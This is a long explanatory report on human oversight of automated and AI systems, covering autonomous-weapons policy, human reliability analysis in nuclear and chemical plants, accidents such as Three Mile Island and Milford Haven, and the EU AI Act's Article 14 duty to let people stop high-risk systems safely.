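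In a talk reported in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), Cummings also showed that a few pieces of tape could make a computer vision system read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. She considered such systems too brittle for safety-critical uses and thought that humans had to stay involved where uncertainty was likely. Certification may therefore work best for a narrow task against a well-understood target, and worst where an enemy is trying to deceive the machine.

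Tests are also useless if nobody acts on the results. Hawley writes that operational tests between the two Iraq wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident that later killed three airmen. Since testing had already revealed the problem, the Army needed a rule that kept crews from using automatic mode until the problem was fixed.

### What US policy requires

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every attack. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Operators must have training, an understandable interface, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

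Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this approval, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against objects such as missiles when an attack is too fast or heavy for people to handle. Patriot's automatic mode seems to fit this exemption, although it must still meet the testing and training requirements.

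The directive's word "appropriate" sensibly leaves commanders room to use a veto against ballistic missiles and prior approval against aircraft, but it also makes compliance easy to claim. Hawley found that an older requirement for "positive human control" over air defence had little effect, because nobody had defined it clearly and officials thought an operator at the console was enough. The directive's requirement for realistic testing is more useful, if the tests include the crew as well as the weapon.

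### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Countries disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and restrictions, and whether to make them binding.

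A review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. It gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had voted for negotiations in the UN General Assembly's First Committee the month before.

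The convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters reporting, about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

Hepworth and colleagues note that the expert group now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of meaningful human control. Governments may find the new phrase easier to accept, but it leaves them to decide whether a crew with one minute, a misleading symbol and no link to headquarters would count as exercising judgement or control.

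## Plant operators responding to alarms

Operators in nuclear plants and refineries often have minutes or hours to deal with a fault, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute. Engineers estimate how likely the operators are to fail so that they can include that figure in the plant's risk assessment, alongside the failure rates of its pumps and valves. They call this work human reliability analysis, and its main product is the human error probability.

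### Failure probabilities from a handbook

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is one of the oldest methods still in use. Swain and Guttmann described it in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published as a draft in 1980 and completed in 1983. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into steps and looks up an error probability for each. For example, the probability of skipping an item in a long written procedure is about 0.01, or 0.003 if operators tick off each step.

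The probability that a crew fails to diagnose an event depends on the time since the first compelling signal, usually an alarm. The 1983 handbook gives these values for a control-room crew dealing with a single abnormal event.

| Time since the signal | Chance that the crew has not diagnosed the event | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 | none given |
| 10 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 to 1 |
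| 20 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.001 | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 60 minutes | 0.0001 | 0.000003 to 0.003 |
| About a day | 0.00001 | 0.0000003 to 0.0003 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, the values follow a simple rule, in which $t$ is the time in minutes:

$$P(\text{no diagnosis}) = 10^{-t/10}$$

Each extra 10 minutes for diagnosis cuts the chance of failure tenfold, but the crew also needs time to act. If a plant can go 30 minutes without intervention and the valve work takes 10, only 20 minutes are left for diagnosis, and the chance of failure rises from 0.001 to 0.01. A method published by the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, also splits recovery into diagnosis and action, but its diagnosis curves come from simulator data.

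The analyst then adjusts the values. The handbook recommends the upper end of the range if the crew has never trained for the event, and the lower end if the event is well known and the crew has practised it. Moderately high stress doubles the error probability for an experienced operator following a step-by-step procedure and multiplies it by five for a task that requires continuous judgement. For novices, the multipliers are four and ten. Very low workload also doubles the error probability, which partly accounts for the vigilance decrement.

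A further adjustment deals with colleagues who check each other. Suppose that a second operator would miss a problem with probability $N$ when working alone. If the first operator has already missed it, the second is more likely to miss it too, because they share the same displays and assumptions. The handbook gives the second operator's chance of failure as

$$\frac{1+19N}{20}, \quad \frac{1+6N}{7} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{1+N}{2}$$

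for low, moderate and high dependence. With $N$ at 0.1, these come to about 15%, 23% and 55%. Two independent operators would both miss the problem once in 100 times, but two highly dependent ones would do so more than five times in 100.

The evidence behind these numbers is weak. Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on expert judgement and on sparse measurements, largely from the 1960s and mostly from outside the nuclear industry. The smallest values are also practically impossible to check, because confirming a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 similar emergencies without a failure.

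### Fourteen crews in a Norwegian simulator

NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study*, published in 2014, reports the most thorough test of such methods. Fourteen crews of licensed operators from one nuclear plant each faced four simulated emergencies at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used various methods, including versions of THERP, to predict how the crews would perform. The analysts did not know the results when they made their predictions, and the assessors did not learn them until they had finished reviewing the predictions.

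Two of the emergencies began with a leak in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to make steam for the turbine. When a tube separating the two breaks, radioactive water leaks into the clean supply. The crew has to find and isolate the leaking generator, then cool the reactor's water and lower its pressure until the leak stops. In the harder version, a steam pipe had also broken, and the radiation readings crews normally use to detect a leak were missing.

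In the other two emergencies, the steam generators lost their water supply and began to boil dry. If the crew can't restore the supply, it has to open relief valves and pump cold water straight into the reactor's cooling system ("bleed and feed"). The procedure required crews to start bleed and feed when the water level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the harder version, two of the three level gauges were faulty and would never show less than 12%.

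| Task | Crews that failed, basic version | Crews that failed, harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and isolate the leaking generator | 1 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Cool the reactor's water | 1 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Lower its pressure | 1 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Start bleed and feed before the generators ran dry | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Simulator problems reduced the number of crews in the last row to ten. "Failed" here means that a crew did not meet the study's criteria, which were often stricter than those in a plant's risk assessment. Every crew eventually found and isolated the leaking generator.

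The crews all had the same procedures and similar training, but their times varied widely. In the harder leak scenario, they reached the step for lowering the pressure 29 to 59 minutes after the tube broke. That step took an average of 5 minutes 50 seconds, ranging from 2 minutes 22 seconds to 16 minutes 26 seconds. The slowest crew spent five minutes meeting about a faulty pump and another five moving to the next step, which offered a different way to lower the pressure.

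The seven crews that were late with bleed and feed started it between 4 and 24 minutes after the generators ran dry. Two had suspected the gauges but kept trying to restore the normal water supply. In one of these two crews, the operators thought the readings were wrong but the supervisor disagreed. The other five did not spot the fault in time, though two of them had the level trends on display.

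Two of the three successful crews had accidentally raised the reactor's pressure, which triggered another instruction to start bleed and feed. Only the third, one of ten crews in all, recognised that the readings were false and acted in time. It had gained extra minutes by lowering the pressure in the generators slowly.

### How well the methods predicted the crews

Even without the highest and lowest estimates for each task, the analysts' predicted failure probabilities differed by a factor of about ten in the water-supply scenarios and, on average, about 100 in the leak scenarios. A hundredfold difference could affect whether a plant relies on its operators or installs an automatic system.

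Some estimates for the hardest tasks were much too low. In some cases the analysts overlooked the diagnosis that crews still have to do while following a procedure. In others they described the difficulties correctly but did not raise their estimates to match. Many analysts also ranked the leak tasks in the wrong order of difficulty. No method was consistently pessimistic, so a regulator cannot guarantee a cautious estimate by choosing a particular one.

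The standard values in the THERP table can be misleading. Crews in the harder leak scenario had 25 minutes to identify and isolate the leaking generator. If isolation took 5 minutes, they had 20 left for diagnosis, for which the table gives a 1% chance of failure, or 10% at the upper end of its range. Half the crews took longer than 25 minutes. The comparison is a little unfair, because the table counts time from a compelling signal and the scenario was designed to hide one. But a person is often needed to diagnose a fault because the signals are hidden or conflicting.

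Analysts were too pessimistic about recovery. Most used THERP's dependence formulas, which assume that a crew that has failed once is more likely to fail again. All seven crews that were late with bleed and feed started it within the extra 25 minutes the study allowed, one with a minute to spare. Once the generators were dry, the false gauges showed flat lines at different levels, which made the fault easier to recognise. More time can therefore help operators because they can think for longer and may see better evidence of the fault.

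The study is stronger evidence about why crews fail than about how often they fail. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. The crews also had fewer members than usual and worked with an unfamiliar screen-based interface, which probably made them slower. But they knew something was about to go wrong, unlike a crew on an ordinary night shift.

### How much credit an operator gets

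With estimates this uncertain, some nuclear rules do not rely on operators in the first minutes of an accident. Germany's safety rules, for example, require automatic systems to control the accidents a plant is designed for, so that no manual action is necessary in the first 30 minutes. Operators may act earlier, but the safety case cannot depend on it. In the THERP table, the chance that a crew has failed to diagnose the problem after 30 minutes is one in 1,000. The Halden crews show that a misleading gauge can delay diagnosis for most of that period, so 30 minutes does not guarantee enough time to respond.

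Chemical plants and refineries use a limit based on probability instead of time. Engineers usually claim no more than a tenfold reduction in risk for an operator's response to an alarm, which means assuming that the response fails at least one time in ten. In *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, this figure is a threshold above which stricter requirements apply. Up to a factor of ten, the alarm is a "low integrity" safety function, although it still needs more training, testing and documentation than an ordinary alarm. Above ten, the plant must treat the whole arrangement as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. The process-safety standard IEC 61511, which Britain has adopted as BS EN 61511, allows an operator to be part of such a system.

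The higher claim is difficult to support because it covers more than the person. EEMUA's *Safety Related Alarm*, a definition from a British association of industrial equipment users, requires the average failure probability of the complete function, including the operator's action, to be below 0.1. Suppose that the sensor fails 2% of the time, the alarm 1%, the shut-off valve 3% and the operator 5%. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one part fails is

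$$1 - (0.98 \times 0.99 \times 0.97 \times 0.95) \approx 0.106$$

An operator who succeeds 95% of the time is therefore not quite good enough. Even with a perfect operator, the probability of failure would be about 0.059, which is a 17-fold reduction in risk. To claim a hundredfold reduction, the plant would need much better equipment as well as an operator who almost never failed.

HSE does not say what failure probability to assume for the operator. It warns that methods for estimating this probability need expert users and are open to error, which fits the Halden results. The tenfold convention is crude, but it stops a company from justifying a missing safety system with an optimistic guess about how reliably its staff will respond.

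### Adding an automatic trip

Suppose that a plant has one dangerous event a year, such as a tank starting to overfill, and that the operator fails to stop it 10% of the time. The plant can expect one accident every ten years. Now add an automatic trip, a device that shuts off the flow by itself, and suppose that it fails 1% of the time. If its failures are independent of the operator's, the expected number of accidents is

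$$1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001 \text{ a year}$$

or one in a thousand years. The operator still contributes a tenfold reduction, but the plant no longer depends mainly on a person.

A shared sensor removes most of this benefit. Let $o$ be the operator's total chance of failure, $a$ the trip's, and $s$ the chance that a sensor used by both has failed. When the sensor fails, the alarm stays silent and the trip does nothing, so the chance that both protections fail is

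$$s + \frac{(o-s)(a-s)}{1-s}$$

If the sensor accounts for half of the trip's failures, $s$ is 0.005, and the result is about 0.0055. Accidents would then happen about once every 180 years on average instead of every 1,000, although neither the operator nor the trip has become less reliable on its own. Better training would help little, because even an operator who always responded correctly to the alarm would extend the interval only to 200 years.

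The gauge may also cause the dangerous event. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while the tank was filling. Operators had no reason to stop the flow, because their readings and alarms came from the same gauge. An independent high-level switch should have shut off the supply, but it was not working either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The rate at which operators respond to alarms doesn't cover cases like this, in which the alarm never sounds.

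### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Too many alarms can also prevent an operator from responding effectively. On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. Staff kept one large unit running, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve on the outlet of one of its vessels was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into the vessel and eventually overwhelmed the system that carries waste gas to the flare. Early in the afternoon, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable material, which exploded and injured 26 people.

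In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm took five seconds to read and acknowledge, the operators would have needed more than 11 minutes even if they split the alarms between them, with no time to work out what the alarms meant. Under the main British guide to alarm systems, up to ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a disturbance is manageable and more than 100 is clearly excessive.

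HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists too many alarms among the causes, along with displays that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance and a modification whose effects nobody had assessed. The operators would have learned more from simply comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving the vessel than from most of the alarms. HSE also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

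Alarm floods undermine the assumption that an operator fails 10% of the time. Suppose nine in ten dangerous events produce a single clear alarm, which operators miss 2% of the time, and the tenth produces a flood, in which they miss the important alarm 80% of the time. The average failure rate is still about 10%, but more than four-fifths of the failures happen during floods. A large disturbance is also likely to cause several dangerous events at once, and the risk assessment may have relied on the same two people to respond to each of them. Removing alarms that need no response is therefore a safety measure, as is an automatic trip, which works however busy the operators are.

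### An intervention that made matters worse

The previous calculations treat an operator's failure as a failure to act. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, the operators acted and made the accident much worse. One of the plant's two reactors lost its normal water supply and shut down automatically. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, as intended, but then stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

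Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes and began replacing the lost water. Less than three minutes later, the operators stopped one pump and cut back the flow from the other. The water level in the pressuriser, the tank that regulates the reactor's pressure, was rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely. A high level normally means the reactor has plenty of water. But the valve at the top of the tank was open, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water.

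Nobody closed off the leak for more than two hours, by which time the core was severely damaged. About half of it melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also criticised their training, the control room and the failure to pass on warnings from a similar event at another plant.

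Part of the Halden study in effect tested how crews respond to a misleading indicator. In the harder leak scenario, a relief valve stayed slightly open after crews had used it and tried to close it. Seven crews had an indicator showing that the valve was open, and all seven sent the command to close a backup valve within the five minutes allowed. The other seven had an indicator showing that it was closed, and none of them sent the command in time. If the indicator had made no difference, the chance of all seven failures falling in the second group would have been 1 in 3,432. These crews were trained almost 30 years after the accident at Three Mile Island, where operators also believed a misleading valve indicator. The NRC points out that the pressure was steady or rising for most crews and that clearer signs of the leak would have appeared later, so five minutes was a harsh limit.

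An operator who can switch off an automatic protection adds another way for it to fail. In the overfilling example, with independent sensors, the operator and the trip together allowed one accident in a thousand years. If the operator wrongly disables the trip in just 1% of dangerous events, and an accident always follows, the expected rate rises to about 0.011 a year, or one accident every 91 years. Mistaken overrides then add ten times as much to the accident rate as all the other failures in the calculation combined.

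Locking operators out would cause other accidents. When a steam generator tube breaks, the crew has to stop the emergency pumps at the right moment because the water they add keeps feeding the leak. All 14 Halden crews did this correctly in the basic scenario, which the NRC attributes to good training and a clear procedure. It is better to specify the conditions under which operators may stop the pumps and to give them reliable readings of those conditions. HSE lists preventing hazardous manual actions, as well as hazardous automatic ones, among the functions of a plant's control systems. Engineers often prevent hazardous manual actions with an interlock, which blocks a command until the plant is in a suitable state.

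### Why stopping is not always safe

An emergency stop is usually the simplest way to override a conveyor belt, but a continuous process still holds heat, pressure and reacting chemicals after someone presses the button. Just after a nuclear reactor shuts down, radioactive decay still produces about 6% of its full heat output, or roughly 170 megawatts for the reactor at Three Mile Island. An hour later, it still produces around 1%. The Three Mile Island reactor shut down within seconds of the first fault, but its core melted because the cooling failed afterwards.

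Stopping equipment abruptly can also be dangerous in a chemical plant. If an operator cuts the power to a reactor in which the chemicals generate their own heat, the stirrer and cooling pumps may stop while the reaction continues. A furnace's tubes can overheat if the flow through them stops before the burners do, and closing a valve on a long pipeline too quickly can cause a damaging surge of pressure. An emergency shutdown therefore has to follow a planned sequence, which might cut the feed and the heating but keep the cooling on and send excess gas to the flare. Safety standards for machinery also distinguish between cutting the power at once and keeping it on until the machine has come to a controlled halt.

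Restarting also carries a risk. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, happened while operators were starting up a unit after maintenance. If a shutdown and restart together had a one in 1,000 chance of causing an accident as serious as the one the operator fears, then, ignoring the cost of lost production, stopping would make sense only if carrying on were more likely to cause such an accident. A single doubtful reading might not justify stopping. The case for stopping was much stronger at Milford Haven, where liquid was building up in the unit and alarms were coming faster than two people could read them.

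## The European duty to let a person stop a high-risk AI system

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies to design any AI system that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it, correct it and stop it in a safe condition. Similarly, an operator who shuts down a chemical reactor needs the cooling to keep running. The duty under Article 14 will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and it covers few of the machines in the accidents described so far.

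### The clauses of Article 14

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. This oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. More dangerous or autonomous systems need stronger measures. The provider can build these into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or do both.

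The article then lists what the operator must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". One requirement is to understand the system's capacities and limits and to monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour. A company that left a safety-critical function out of the manual, as happened with MCAS, would struggle to meet this requirement.

Operators must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a weak safeguard because awareness does not reliably change behaviour. Volvo's test-track drivers knew their car's limits, and many still hit the obstacle. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think the clause is out of place because it mentions only this bias and leaves out many others, exhaustion and lack of motivation.

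Another clause requires that operators can interpret the system's output correctly. The misleading valve light at Three Mile Island would have failed this test.

The operator must be free not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. This freedom works best for decisions that can wait, such as a loan refusal, which a bank employee can reverse later. If the system closes a valve and a pipe bursts, the operator can't undo the damage by reopening the valve.

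Finally, the operator must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". For physical machines, the safe state matters most, because a machine can halt and still be dangerous. For example, a robotaxi can stop in the path of an ambulance, and a reactor can shut down without cooling.

Article 14 also has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check protects people much better if the second person does not see the first one's answer, as is also true when plant operators check each other's work.

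The article sets no required response time, maximum workload or minimum success rate for the people who oversee a system. Providers have to make it possible for them to intervene, which is easier than showing that they will do so in practice.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

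A provider can supply an excellent stop command, but the deployer makes other important decisions, such as how many systems one person supervises and how long a shift lasts. The Act calls for "necessary support" but gives the deployer no figures for these decisions. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act could have stated more clearly what it requires of the provider, the deployer and the operator.

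*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and weakened a related duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI were sufficiently literate in it. They now have to take measures to support that literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level. The training requirement in Article 26 still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems. A superficial course would be a poor way to meet that requirement if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to automation bias.

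### Which machines the duty covers

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore doesn't cover a European army's missile defences, even if they fire automatically. Such weapons remain subject to humanitarian law and to national policies like the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

Road vehicles, trains and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the Act leaves human oversight to those laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to an automated car, whose maker must instead meet rules such as UN Regulation 157. When the Commission writes rules for AI safety components in aviation, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account", and the Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The wording allows the Commission to depart from Article 14 where flying requires it, since an aircraft cannot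 stop in mid-air.

Industrial machinery moved into the same group in 2026. Under the original Act, Article 14 would have applied directly to an AI safety component in a factory robot. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must "reflect" the Act's requirements, a firmer instruction than the one for aviation. The machinery regulation also has its own rules on emergency stops.

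Article 14 still covers AI safety components used to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It also applies directly to safety components in some products that need outside certification, such as lifts and pressure equipment. It could therefore cover an AI protection system in a power station. Refineries are not on the list of critical infrastructure, though some of their pressure equipment might qualify.

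The Omnibus also changed the definition of a safety component. A component counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience or efficiency does not count unless its failure would be dangerous. That exception is valuable because a function that improves a machine's handling or fuel use can still kill people if it fails.

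Most older automation falls outside the Act. The Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, which excludes software that only follows fixed rules written by people. MCAS would probably not have qualified as AI, and neither would an ordinary high-level trip on a petrol tank.

The Omnibus postponed Article 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes critical infrastructure, the start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of the product they belong to, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

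Even after the requirements take effect, a company can keep selling a high-risk system that doesn't meet them if it sold an identical unit before the relevant date and hasn't significantly changed the design since. A private water company could therefore buy a new AI controller in 2029 that never had to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

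### A night shift at a water company

Sterz and colleagues, who come from law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, tried to say when oversight is effective. They start from its purpose, which they take to be reducing risk, and conclude that an operator needs

- causal power, or the ability to change the outcome
- epistemic access, or enough knowledge of the situation and of what to do about it
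- self-control, or the ability to choose an action and carry it out
- fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

Each of these is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much is enough for a given job.

In a hypothetical case, a water company's AI system monitors pressure across a city and closes valves when it detects a burst main. A faulty sensor reports a sudden drop in pressure, and the system starts to shut the main that supplies a hospital. The operator has six minutes before the hospital loses water.

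The operator needs a command that reopens the valve. A button that only halts the software might leave the valve half shut. It would then be what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, which seems to give the operator influence but makes no real difference. Article 14 deals with this fairly well, because it requires the provider to work out what a safe state would be. The safe state isn't obvious, since reopening the valve would be wrong if the main really had burst.

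The operator must also realise that the reading is false. Under Article 14, the display should show clearly that the system has detected a burst, but that detection would be based on the faulty sensor. Operators at Buncefield had the same problem when their readings and alarms all came from one stuck gauge. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14's list of operator abilities never mentions the system's input, which this operator needs to check. A second, independent pressure reading would help the operator more than a better explanation of the first.

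Sterz and colleagues count oversight as ineffective if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind is bound to wander, so self-control in their sense has little to do with character. After five quiet hours, the operator might take three minutes to notice the alert, which uses up half the time budget. Article 14 does not mention shift length or boredom, and the deployer's duty to provide support covers them only vaguely.

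Even an operator who understands the problem may hesitate to intervene. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who have to file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone if they think they could not justify changing it. Praising staff for following the system would make this worse. The Act barely addresses such motives, although the threat of fines gives companies a reason to take oversight seriously.

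Article 14 would probably give this operator a working command and a readable display, but it would not show how many of the company's operators could reopen the valve within six minutes.

### Oversight as an excuse for a poor system

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that duties of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that, on the available evidence, people cannot reliably do the oversight they require. The rule then makes a flawed system look acceptable, because the organisation using the system can point to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green wanted institutions to adopt a system only after producing evidence that people can oversee it.

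Green was writing about decisions by public bodies, and the argument may not apply to machines. But something similar happened with the 737 MAX, where Boeing's confidence in pilots made it easier to justify relying on a single sensor.

Simple arithmetic shows when this cancels the benefit of having an operator. Let $a$ be the chance that the automatic protection fails when the designer has no operator to rely on, $a'$ the chance after the designer has counted on one, and $h$ the chance that the operator fails. If the failures are independent, adding the operator makes the system safer only when

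$$a'h < a$$

In the earlier example of the overfilling tank, the automatic trip failed 1% of the time and the operator 10%, so both failed 0.1% of the time. If the designer relied on the operator and chose a cheaper trip that failed 20% of the time, both would fail 2% of the time, twice as often as the better trip alone.

Article 14 partly guards against this. Oversight is meant in particular for risks that persist "despite the application of other requirements", which include accuracy and robustness, so a provider should not be able to excuse an unreliable system by adding a stop button. However, the Act sets no limit on how much risk reduction a provider may attribute to the operator, whereas process plants that claim more than a tenfold reduction must meet the stricter requirements of IEC 61511.

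Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence on human oversight is mixed, but cite studies in which people caught automated errors. They advise against dismissing oversight, and against requiring it by law without saying what makes it effective. That advice seems right for physical machines, where success depends heavily on how much time the person has and how good the display is.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, accept that a person can control a system well if its designers plan for this and can give good reasons to think it will work. They also describe systems that include people only "to check a box" and were never built to act on those people's judgement. Some machines are too fast for a person to supervise, and they give the example of a fuel-injection pump, which engineers keep safe by setting its limits in advance.

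The problem is more awkward when a system is slow enough to supervise but people buy it so that they don't have to. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, judge the Act's oversight duties ill-suited to AI agents, which pursue long tasks largely without human help. A rule that assumes regular human attention may have no practical effect on such systems.

### Who takes the blame

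Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned with what happens after an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, but one that protects the technology rather than the people inside. The nearest operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. Three Mile Island was one of her main examples.

The conditions for effective oversight can help identify such cases. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against using this as a legal test. By this standard, the tactical director whose order launched the Patriot missile at the F/A-18 lacked the necessary knowledge, so the proposed reprimand fits Elish's description well.

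The Uber operator in Tempe fits Elish's idea less well, because she had more control over the outcome than the idea assumes. She was partly to blame, but Uber's own failings make it hard to justify criminal charges against her alone.

Article 14 could make such outcomes more or less likely. After an accident, a company can now show that a trained and authorised operator had a stop button. But the provider and deployer have legal duties of their own, so the operator's lawyer can ask whether the button brought the system to a safe state and whether the company gave the operator enough support.

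### Interventions short of a full stop

A working stop command is usually better than none, as long as the designer does not weaken the other protections. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, took a similar position in its 2025 guidance, *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. It considered many common assumptions about oversight too optimistic but still recommended ways to make oversight work.

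Herrmann (2026) argues in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* that designers should offer more than an emergency stop. By "intervenability" he means an interface that shows people the relevant part of an automated process, suggests what they could do, and lets them start, finish or undo an intervention quickly. Each intervention ends after a set time or event, and the automation then resumes. He thinks people should not have to intervene routinely, because a system that needs constant correction should be reconfigured or replaced.

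One of his examples is an AI system that tells a plant operator to replace a pump because its pressure is fluctuating. The operator could reject the advice and keep a spare pump ready, to see whether the old one really fails. Or the operator could temporarily raise the level of fluctuation that triggers a warning, and check whether the new setting would have missed any genuine failures in past cases. Either way, the operator learns how far to trust the system, which is practice that the supervisors Bainbridge described rarely got.

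Because the system returns to normal automatically, nobody can forget to switch it back on. The water company's operator could hold the valve open for 20 minutes while a colleague checked the pressure by other means. But resuming is safe only if the fault has gone. MCAS resumed by itself while the sensor reading was still false. The water company's interface would need to warn the operator before the hold expired and make the hold easy to extend.

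Herrmann bases his proposal on earlier research and worked examples. Testing whether it improves safety would require comparing operators who have these options with those who have only a stop button. The extra options could slow people down in an emergency.

### Whether anyone has to test the operator

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, technical standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into specifications. Providers can use the standards to show that they comply, but courts would still make the final decision on whether oversight was effective.

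The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still a draft in autumn 2026. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition, was open for public comment until 7 October. The summary in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, mainly for providers and not specific to any sector, but does not mention any measured test of whether operators intervene correctly and in time. A standard for every sector could hardly set one pass mark for both a water valve and a hiring tool, but it could require each provider to choose its own and test against it. Providers have no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow until the standards bodies adopt a final version.

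Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and the tests must cover compliance with Article 14, on human oversight. But providers choose the metrics, so a company could test a stop button 1,000 times on a bench and find that it always worked, without measuring how often an operator would press it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, a 2025 position paper, considers methods ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the water company has a stop command, a manual and a trained operator, but it would not reveal that half the night staff respond too late.

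A useful experiment would not have to be enormous. If operators failed 10% of the time, the chance that 29 of them would all succeed is

$$0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$$

If 29 operators each faced the false pressure reading once and all kept the hospital supplied, the company could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 10%. A test that allowed one failure would need 46 operators. Showing a failure rate below 1% would take 299 operators with no failures, which is too many for most companies.

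The trials should be unannounced and take place during ordinary shifts, on a simulator or with the valves safely disconnected, because people who know a test is coming will be more alert than usual. If a small water company employs fewer than 29 control-room operators, the provider could combine results from several customers with similar staffing and displays.
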